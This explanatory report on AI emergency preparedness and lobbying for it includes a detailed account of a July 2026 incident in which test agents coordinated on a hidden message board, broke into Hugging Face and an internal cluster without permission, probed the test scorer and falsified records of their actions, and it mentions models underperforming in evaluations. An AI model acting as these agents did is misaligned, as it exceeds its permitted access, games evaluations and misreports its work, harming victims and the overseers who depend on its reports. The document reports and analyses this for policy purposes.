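# Lobbying Governments and Employers to Prepare for AI Risks: The Case, the Available Measures and the Methods

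## What AI preparedness means and who can provide it

AI preparedness is the work that governments and organisations do before an AI-related emergency so that they notice it early, limit the damage and respond well. Much of this work is mundane, such as setting up an emergency phone line with trained staff, writing a plan for who may switch a system off, and running a drill to test the plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the US federal government, borrows the idea from the older fields of counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also have to get ready for events whose form and date nobody knows.

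Preparedness is distinct from prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops an emergency from happening, as when a company decides not to release a dangerous model. Response is what people do once the emergency has begun, and preparedness largely means having ready what they will need. Resilience is the ability of people, services and infrastructure to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for a week is resilient to both a rogue AI system and a flood. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, through misuse, malfunction or acting outside its permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have become an AI incident but did not.

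### Three ways of dividing the work

Wasil and colleagues describe three plausible emergencies, ask how the government would detect each one and prevent or respond to it, and list the gaps. In one scenario, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer can no longer control it. In another, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it. In the last, users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The method is good at finding small, fixable failures. In the loss-of-control scenario, for example, some employees are alarmed by what their company is doing but don't know whom in government to call.

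*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides preparedness into three abilities a government needs: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. Situational awareness means monitoring new AI capabilities and risks and understanding what they mean for the country. Policy agility means changing the rules quickly when a risk materialises, and incident response means containing the damage. Policy agility is the unusual one of the three, included because AI changes faster than governments ordinarily make policy, so a government that waits for full evidence before drafting anything will probably act late.

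China's scheme follows the calendar of a disaster. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases, and in September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidance that applies them to generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest AI measures for each phase. The schemes line up roughly like this:

| Task | Wasil and colleagues | Egan and colleagues | China's four phases |
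|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the emergency from happening | Prevent | Policy agility | Prevention and preparedness |
| Write plans in advance | Respond | Policy agility | Prevention and preparedness |
| Notice the emergency | Detect | Situational awareness | Monitoring and early warning |
| Contain it | Respond | Incident response | Response and rescue |
| Learn from it | No separate heading | Incident response | Recovery and reconstruction |

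In the top row, authors disagree about what preparedness means. Zhang and colleagues use the word for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. Their main proposal is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published commitment to test for dangerous abilities and to act when a model crosses a set threshold. Most people would call that prevention. Wasil and colleagues are not quite consistent, since they mention detecting and preparing for threats in their abstract but include preventing them in the body of the paper. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, focuses more on responding once an incident has begun, with recommendations grouped under detection, escalation and containment.

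The definition of preparedness matters to anyone asking for money. A ministry that pays for model testing can truthfully report that it funds preparedness in Zhang's sense, even if nobody has a plan for responding when something goes wrong. The narrower sense, which for a building would include alarms and fire escapes but count the building code as prevention, is more useful for lobbying because the work it covers can be missing even where safety rules are strict.

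### Four kinds of emergency, and who can act

Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". Governments have the duty to protect the public, but the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have most of the technical knowledge. Employers that only use AI make up a third group, and they run the services that would fail. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) listed utilities, financial firms, hospitals and communications systems among those at risk.

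Deliberate misuse is the most familiar kind of emergency. In April 2025 the developer Anthropic reported that a user with limited technical skill had used its model, Claude, to write malware that normally takes more expertise. Developers are best placed to act because they can monitor how people use their services and cut off accounts. Zhang and colleagues credit such monitoring at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with stopping scams, influence operations and malware campaigns. Governments have knowledge that companies lack, especially about weapons, which is why Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency to assess its models. Employers are mostly targets. If an attacker runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, the developer can't see how it is used, so governments and targets have to respond instead.

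Failures can also spread through connected systems. Somani and colleagues warn, in general terms, that a critical failure in an advanced model could disrupt many essential services. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, suggests how this might start. China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. This was only a warning, but a cascade could begin with the same agent holding the same broad permissions in thousands of offices. Employers have the most control over this risk because they decide what an agent is allowed to access and whether staff can still do the job without it. Governments can restrict a product across the public sector, as China's did,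 and developers can repair the fault.

Sudden job loss fits all three schemes awkwardly, because they grew out of security and disaster planning and there is no rogue system to shut down. In October 2025 Chegg, an American homework-help company, cut 388 jobs, about 45 per cent of its workforce, and blamed AI and a drop in visitors from Google. If thousands of companies made similar cuts within a few months, it would be an emergency, and only governments could pay for unemployment support on that scale. Employers control how much notice workers get. Developers are the first to know what the next model can do, and could warn both governments and employers.

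The remaining kind is loss of control, which Somani and colleagues define as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The developer has to act first because the system usually runs on computers the developer owns or rents. Companies that rent out computing power can cut off access to the hardware, governments can coordinate the response and compel action, and any employer whose network the system reaches has to defend itself. In the summer of 2026, each of these parties either had a role or conspicuously lacked one.

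### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to by a human. (An AI agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of those tasks, and some may have no solution. An unreleased research model took most of the actions in the incident. To see what the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the full safeguards used in its public products.

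There had been signs in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during training began leaving one another messages on an internal system, and some reached the internet without permission. The episode was a near miss, and an OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took the internal system down. Security staff wiped the messages when they rebuilt it, but the leaders of the repair did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

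The best account of the next five days comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

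METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, whereas early reports had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any scores. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI published the reasoning of some agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

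METR's evidence has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable". It took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions were affected by the concern that such a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. These limits give little reason to doubt the main counts. A larger limit is that METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the public account of what OpenAI knew, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI.

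The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. They took credentials, gained control of servers and read a limited amount of private data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face later said that they had accessed five customer datasets. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When they gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders' requests from attackers', a problem that few people had planned for. Staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident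 disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand. This is preparedness in the narrow sense, and many employers could do it.

That disclosure, on 16 July, made the break-in public, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew yet whose agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. By then, OpenAI's agents were working their way through its internal network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, staff linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI has since said that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have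 alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, since OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight from this incident. But OpenAI already had monitors of this type in July and had not switched them on for these tests.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the research model, paused some training, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*.

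Public authorities responded after the incident, mostly by asking for information. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that the White House was monitoring the situation. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced that a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency. Authorities had few other means of oversight. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) pointed out that no part of the US government oversaw the capabilities of models that companies use only internally, and that officials often learn of serious incidents only when a company chooses to tell them.

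California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. It wants court orders to change those practices, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed 27 to the public, Xinhua reported. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

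## Why preparedness is underfunded without outside pressure

OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, and the state attorneys general asked their questions after it too. People who lobby for preparedness expect this order of events to repeat itself unless somebody outside pushes for earlier spending. Their argument has three premises:

1. A company bears the full cost of a precaution but only part of the harm it prevents, and rivals may gain from the delay.
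2. Politicians get little credit for disasters that do not happen.
3. Most of the needed expertise sits in a few companies.

If all three claims hold, companies and governments will both spend too little on preparedness if left alone, and outside pressure can do some good. The claims can be tested, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### What a company gains from being careful

Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and prevents £50 million of expected harm. A company that would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, saves £5 million by spending £10 million. If the work also delays a product and £3 million of profit goes to a rival, the company ends up £8 million worse off. The public is still about £40 million better off, because the lost profit went to the rival. In general, the precaution benefits the public whenever H > C, but the company acts only if sH > C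 + D. Here H is the expected harm prevented, s is the company's share of it, C is the cost and D is the profit lost through delay.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, gives reasons to think that s is small for general-purpose AI. Many of the harms fall on third parties, victims struggle to trace them to a particular design choice, and it is unclear how existing liability law applies.

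The race between companies may matter even more than the harm they don't pay for. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through a "takeoff", in which AI progresses from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe destroys every lab's stake, but a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning the commercial prize. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Limiting the computing power each lab may use for research, under a rule that applies to all three, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

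The model also shows why the labs don't slow down by themselves. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by 0.083. With no prize to win, a lab would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. Because of the prize, it refuses the delay even though the reduction is about eleven times that large.

These results describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs raced at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't prove that real labs are racing, but it is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule binding all of them, and forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety still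 leaves the risk at 54 per cent.

Companies have behaved roughly as the premise predicts. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, has no penalties or limit on speed.

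In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and called for slower gains in capability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the race but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's argument warrants some caution because blaming rivals is convenient for any company that would rather not slow down.

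Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider selling a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still spend too little, because it doesn't capture the full value of a safer model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and agencies that spend more than the profit-maximising amount may still spend less than the public needs. But the result suggests that employers need less outside pressure to prevent errors that damage their reputation with customers than to prepare for rare failures that would affect everyone at once.

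### What voters reward

The classic evidence on politicians comes from American floods, storms and droughts. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimated how the vote share of the president's party changed with federal relief and preparedness spending over the three years before each election. It used county-level data for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and national conditions in each year.

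US voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief on average. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

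Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem is not only that a successor collects the credit. Project size doesn't explain it either, since larger projects did no better than small ones. The form of the spending mattered more, at least for relief, where voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but not collective help such as clearing debris.

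Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Lobbyists should be careful with the $15 figure because it is an average, and the next dollar probably prevents less. Healy and Malhotra also found that spending meant to improve the emergency response, such as training firefighters, had no significant effect on damage when they examined it separately. The savings seem to come from other kinds of work, including flood defences, whereas AI preparedness consists largely of plans and training. However, their damage figures cover only property and crops, so they would not include any lives that a well-trained crew saved.

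Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent put prevention (defined to include preparedness) ahead of relief, and 20 per cent chose the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Raising prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending, even though respondents knew that either would mean higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. The sample was not random, but actual votes also suggest support for preparedness. Voters approved 82 per cent of eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects.

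The two findings fit together fairly well, because the survey gave respondents each governor's spending, which hardly anyone knows in a real election. Gilens and colleagues suspect that politicians publicise prevention too little because they misjudge the public, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which state legislators made that mistake. A weaker form of the premise therefore holds. Politicians get little credit for prevention because few people hear about it, and a campaign can help publicise it.

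Nobody has comparable data on votes and AI spending, so how far this applies to AI is partly guesswork. Politicians could well get even less credit from voters for preparing for AI emergencies. In 95 per cent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, a county had suffered at least one damaging natural event in the previous three years, so its voters had some idea of what officials were preparing for, whereas AI emergencies have no such record. Politicians may also prefer to wait for job losses, because support for workers who lose their jobs would pay people directly and an AI emergency plan doesn't. The voting results don't apply to China, whose leaders face no competitive national elections, and apply only loosely to the European Commission, which voters do not elect directly.

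A shock can change the incentives, though perhaps not for long. Experts' warnings about flooding in California had produced little action, but the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, almost three years after the storm, only 2 per cent of voters there called hurricane protection the top concern. The two questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the fall. If AI follows the same pattern, attention to the Hugging Face break-in will have faded by about mid-2029.

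### Who knows enough to act

The premise about expertise is true of the most advanced models. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their models did in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Outsiders can't easily replicate this work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

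Governments won't necessarily underspend. A ministry can hire engineers, and the United Kingdom has set up an AI Security Institute to test advanced models. But an official who can't see a problem can't estimate its cost, and has to ask the companies, which have an interest in how it is described. Several jurisdictions now require some transparency and incident reporting, which should give officials more information, but these rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

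### Is political will or research scarcer?

Some people who already accept the risk think the main shortage is political will, while others think it is knowledge. Which shortage is greater affects where donors should give their money and volunteers should spend their time.

The case for political will begins with well-known measures that go unused. OpenAI, for example, had left monitors off before the break-in, and another research paper would not have changed that. On this view, many officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of an AI system, and persuading them will require several people who don't work together to tell them the same thing. Waiting for a disaster to make the case is also risky, because officials act on a warning only if they already understand the danger and have a proposal ready. Basic measures such as incident reporting would also show whether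 stronger ones are necessary.

One argument for research is that developers can't yet reliably predict how a new model will behave or give numerical assurances that it won't cause a particular harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations. A law that requires a safety test will be less effective if the test is unreliable, and the minister who passed it may think the matter is closed. Lobbying too early can also lock in the wrong rule or tie the subject to one political party. Research makes later lobbying easier, because people can show sceptical officials a clear demonstration of a model misbehaving.

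For preparedness in the narrow sense, political will looks scarcer than technical knowledge. Nobody needs a scientific discovery to staff an emergency phone line or decide who may switch a system off. Research matters more for detection, because a ministry can't rely on a monitor that doesn't work, and it matters most for controlling systems more capable than people. Research and lobbying also compete less than the argument suggests, because a good engineer is not necessarily a good lobbyist.

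### Three objections to the spending

Sceptics often say that the threats are too uncertain to justify the money, and acting on thin evidence can indeed produce useless or harmful policies. But waiting is also risky, since AI systems improve from month to month and major laws typically take years. The objection is strongest against expensive commitments that are hard to reverse, and much weaker against a contact list or a drill, which cost little and are useful in other emergencies. The threats are also less speculative than they were before July 2026.

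Another objection is that the same money would save more lives elsewhere, for example if spent on malaria nets. This is a serious challenge for a charitable donor, and saying that AI could be catastrophic doesn't answer it. The donor needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, how much the spending would reduce that likelihood, and how this compares with the best alternative. Experts disagree widely about the first two. A government faces a different choice, because money that a ministry doesn't spend on AI emergencies is unlikely to go to malaria nets. It is more likely to go to plans for floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. The ministry still has to show that AI deserves funding alongside these, so a funding request needs at least a rough estimate of costs and benefits.

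Public preparedness may lead developers to take larger risks, because they expect others to limit the damage. The effect is probably modest for harm to outsiders, since a developer that already ignores most of that harm has little caution to lose. It could be larger for harm to the developers themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk a disaster, which would end both their profits, if their technology gets ahead of a rising safety threshold. The threshold can represent institutional preparedness. The firms find it easier to hold back together when the threshold rises faster, but also when the risk of disaster beyond it is higher. Preparedness that lowers the risk beyond the threshold could therefore encourage racing. A bigger worry may be that a government with an impressive plan can use it as an excuse not to regulate. A sensible response is to keep developers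 liable for the damage and make them pay part of the cost of preparedness, so that public spending doesn't subsidize recklessness.

### Halting development or building resilience

Some campaigners reject preparedness as a response to AI risks. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. In this view, no preparation would be enough against AI far more capable than people, because emergency planning relies on responders being able to understand the threat, act faster than it does and learn from their mistakes. A system that outthinks them could anticipate the plan, and they might be unable to recover from the first failure.

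The economics of racing gives this view some support. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) argues that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which is what a treaty would arrange. But when firms can't properly observe one another, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up. A halt therefore depends on verification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes a position in between, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

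The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view from PauseAI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They also distinguish capability from power, because a clever system can do little harm unless people give it access and authority. They therefore want resilience to be the main policy against catastrophic risks, with defences spread across many institutions. Email filters should stop phishing, for example, because a request for a model to write a message often doesn't show how the message will be used. They argue that attempts to confine powerful AI to a few approved developers would fail as the knowledge spread, and would meanwhile concentrate power and create single points of failure.

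The main disagreement is over whether society could recover from a serious AI failure. If dangerous systems gain power gradually, people can notice failures and repair them, and a halt would give up large benefits for little in return. If a single failure could be permanent, resilience that depends on learning from failure would not protect against it. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both views. The victim detected the intrusion and recovered, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the agents had found access and authority that no human meant to give them, which weakens the assumption that people will decide how much power AI systems get.

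Preparation is worthwhile even if PauseAI is right that it would fail against a vastly superior system. Less capable systems can cause emergencies too, and nobody knows whether governments will agree to a halt in time. A halt would itself require preparation, including inspectors who can spot a forbidden training run and officials with the legal power to stop it.

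## Turning a risk analysis into a funding request

Finance officials who receive a request for AI preparedness money will ask how much harm each pound would prevent. Getting to an answer takes seven steps, which are the same for a government department and an employer:

1. Write a scenario that names the cause, the systems that fail and how long they are down. "AI-enabled cyberattack" is only a topic, whereas "criminals use AI agents to shut down a payments network for six days" is a scenario.
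2. Set the reasonable worst case, the most severe version of the risk that is still plausible enough to plan for.
3. Estimate the likelihood of that version over a fixed period, and the damage it would do.
4. Break the scenario into stages and find the one that the proposed measure would interrupt.
5. Estimate how much the measure would reduce the likelihood or the damage.
6. Compare the loss it would prevent in an average year with its yearly cost.
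7. State the uncertainty, including how wrong an estimate would have to be to reverse the answer.

In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), health officials draft a scenario before they score it. Someone who starts with the scores can easily make the mistake of multiplying the high likelihood of a minor attack by the damage from a terrible one.

The reasonable worst case also makes different risks comparable. Under official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should provide a challenging yet plausible scenario based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Without a common standard, officials could compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

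The fourth step shows whether the measure fits the scenario. Suppose the criminals steal a password, spread through the payments network, destroy the backups and then shut everything down. Training staff to spot fake emails makes the theft less likely. Offline backups shorten the outage, though they don't stop the attack. A new AI ethics board wouldn't interrupt any of these stages, so it needs a different scenario to justify it.

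A measure is worth its cost when r × p × L > C, where p is the yearly probability of the event, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the expected loss that the measure removes, and C is the measure's yearly cost. If the measure helps against several separate events, its total saving is the sum of r × p × L for each one. An employer's business case should count only the employer's own losses in L and list the harm to others separately, because a finance director may give that harm little weight.

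### How the United Kingdom scores its risks

The United Kingdom publishes its own version of the first three steps in the National Risk Register, which it bases on a classified assessment. A risk register is a ranked list of the risks that an organisation or country faces. For each risk on the British one, a department or agency writes the reasonable worst case and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and experts from inside and outside government challenge the result. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

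| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood is the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once in five years, or in two years for malicious risks, which change faster. For an attack, officials consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. AI could make an attack more likely by increasing capability or vulnerability, even if nobody becomes more hostile. The impact score covers deaths, injuries and cost, as well as effects on essential services, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations.

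The latest National Risk Register, published on 14 July 2026, contains 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. The matrix is for acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) uses a different method to assess 26 chronic risks.

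AI still affects the acute entries. The guide notes that AI can automate and speed up cyberattacks and make them easier to launch. Departments have to show how AI interacts with the acute risks they own. The new entries include cyberattacks on data centres and on water companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that both have a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

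In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss of control. This division is hard to defend after July, because agents breaking into a company over a weekend are an acute event by the government's own definition, unlike a slow decline in competitiveness. Anyone seeking money to prepare for such an event can link it to an entry that already has a score, such as the attack on water companies, or produce a new estimate.

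The matrix, which plots likelihood against impact, is good for spotting large risks but poor for setting budgets, because each square covers a wide range. A risk with just over a 5 per cent chance of killing 201 people can share a square with one that has a 25 per cent chance of killing 1,000, although the expected deaths differ about 25-fold. The top score has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills a million both score 5 for deaths. The matrix also gives a 5 per cent chance the same score whether the risk is assessed over two years or five, although the annual chance is about 2.5 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

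Each risk also appears as a single dot, and for some sensitive risks that dot is an average of several scenarios. The ranges of uncertainty are on separate pages and can be very wide. For the new digital outage scenario, Infosecurity Magazine reported a likelihood from 1 per cent to above 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Single dots are also bad at showing emergencies that coincide, although Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, said the government encourages officials to look for linked and compound risks at every update.

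The biggest omission from a risk analysis, for the purposes of a funding request, is the cost of reducing the risks. A huge risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a medium one with a cheap remedy.

### Where the numbers for AI come from

Officials can estimate the chance of a flood partly by counting past floods. For AI they have four main sources, all of them weaker.

Tests of models provide the most up-to-date evidence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that in the AI Security Institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend. But these tests measure what a model can do, and a funding request needs an estimate of how likely someone is to use it to cause serious harm. An analyst who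 doubles the estimated likelihood of an attack whenever the test result doubles is assuming that only a lack of skill holds attackers back.

Incident records cover events outside the laboratory. Narayan cited several incidents from that summer in which agents went beyond what their operators intended, including some that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had reported. The main weakness of these records is that nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80, public reports would cover only about a third of that company's incidents. A record of small incidents is also a poor guide to the likelihood of a much larger one.

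Surveys of experts can cover events that have never happened. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. Such answers depend heavily on the question. The survey's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so a million deaths equates to $10 trillion, a hundred times the other threshold. One expert could be estimating the chance of a financial crash and another the chance of a plague. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

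Step-by-step risk models split a scenario into stages and multiply the probabilities. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered pathogen. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and such an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The combined risk is 1 per cent. If safer research halved the first probability, or wastewater monitoring halved the second, the risk would fall by half a percentage point. But once one measure is in place, the other removes only another quarter of a point. A funding request that adds up the separate reductions from measures against the same risk therefore overstates their combined effect.

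Step-by-step models suit funding requests best because they show where a measure would act. Their main weakness is that errors multiply. An analyst whose estimate is twice the true probability at each of five stages gets a result 32 times too high. The result can also be too low, because a model leaves out any route to disaster that its builder didn't imagine. Before July 2026, a model of what could go wrong in a hacking test would probably not have included hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board.

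### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An AI-assisted attack on a payments network would cost £5 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is £100 million a year. A monitoring team would cost £40 million a year and cut the expected loss by a quarter, or £25 million. The team would cost more than it saves, so it fails the cost-benefit test.

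The next step is to calculate the break-even point. If the yearly chance of an attack were 3.2 per cent, the expected loss would be £160 million, and a team that removed a quarter of it would save £40 million, exactly what the team costs. Officials then only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below 3.2 per cent. If they accept the 2 per cent estimate, the team would have to remove 40 per cent of the expected loss to pay for itself.

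Now suppose there is a separate and rarer event, an attack that spreads from the payments network to banks and power companies. It would cost £20 billion and has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year. If the team reduces this loss by the same share, the request passes:

| Invented event | Loss | Yearly chance | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the payments network | £5bn | 2% | £100m | £25m |
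| Attack that spreads | £20bn | 0.5% | £100m | £25m |
| Both | | | £200m | £50m |

Rare, severe cases often decide the result in this way. The second attack is a quarter as likely as the first but four times as costly, so its expected cost is the same, and an analyst who considered only the more typical attack would have rejected a worthwhile measure. The UK's matrix would not show this either, because it would plot the attacks as two separate dots, with no sign that the same £40 million helps with both. On economic cost alone, the first attack would score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the second would score 2 and 5.

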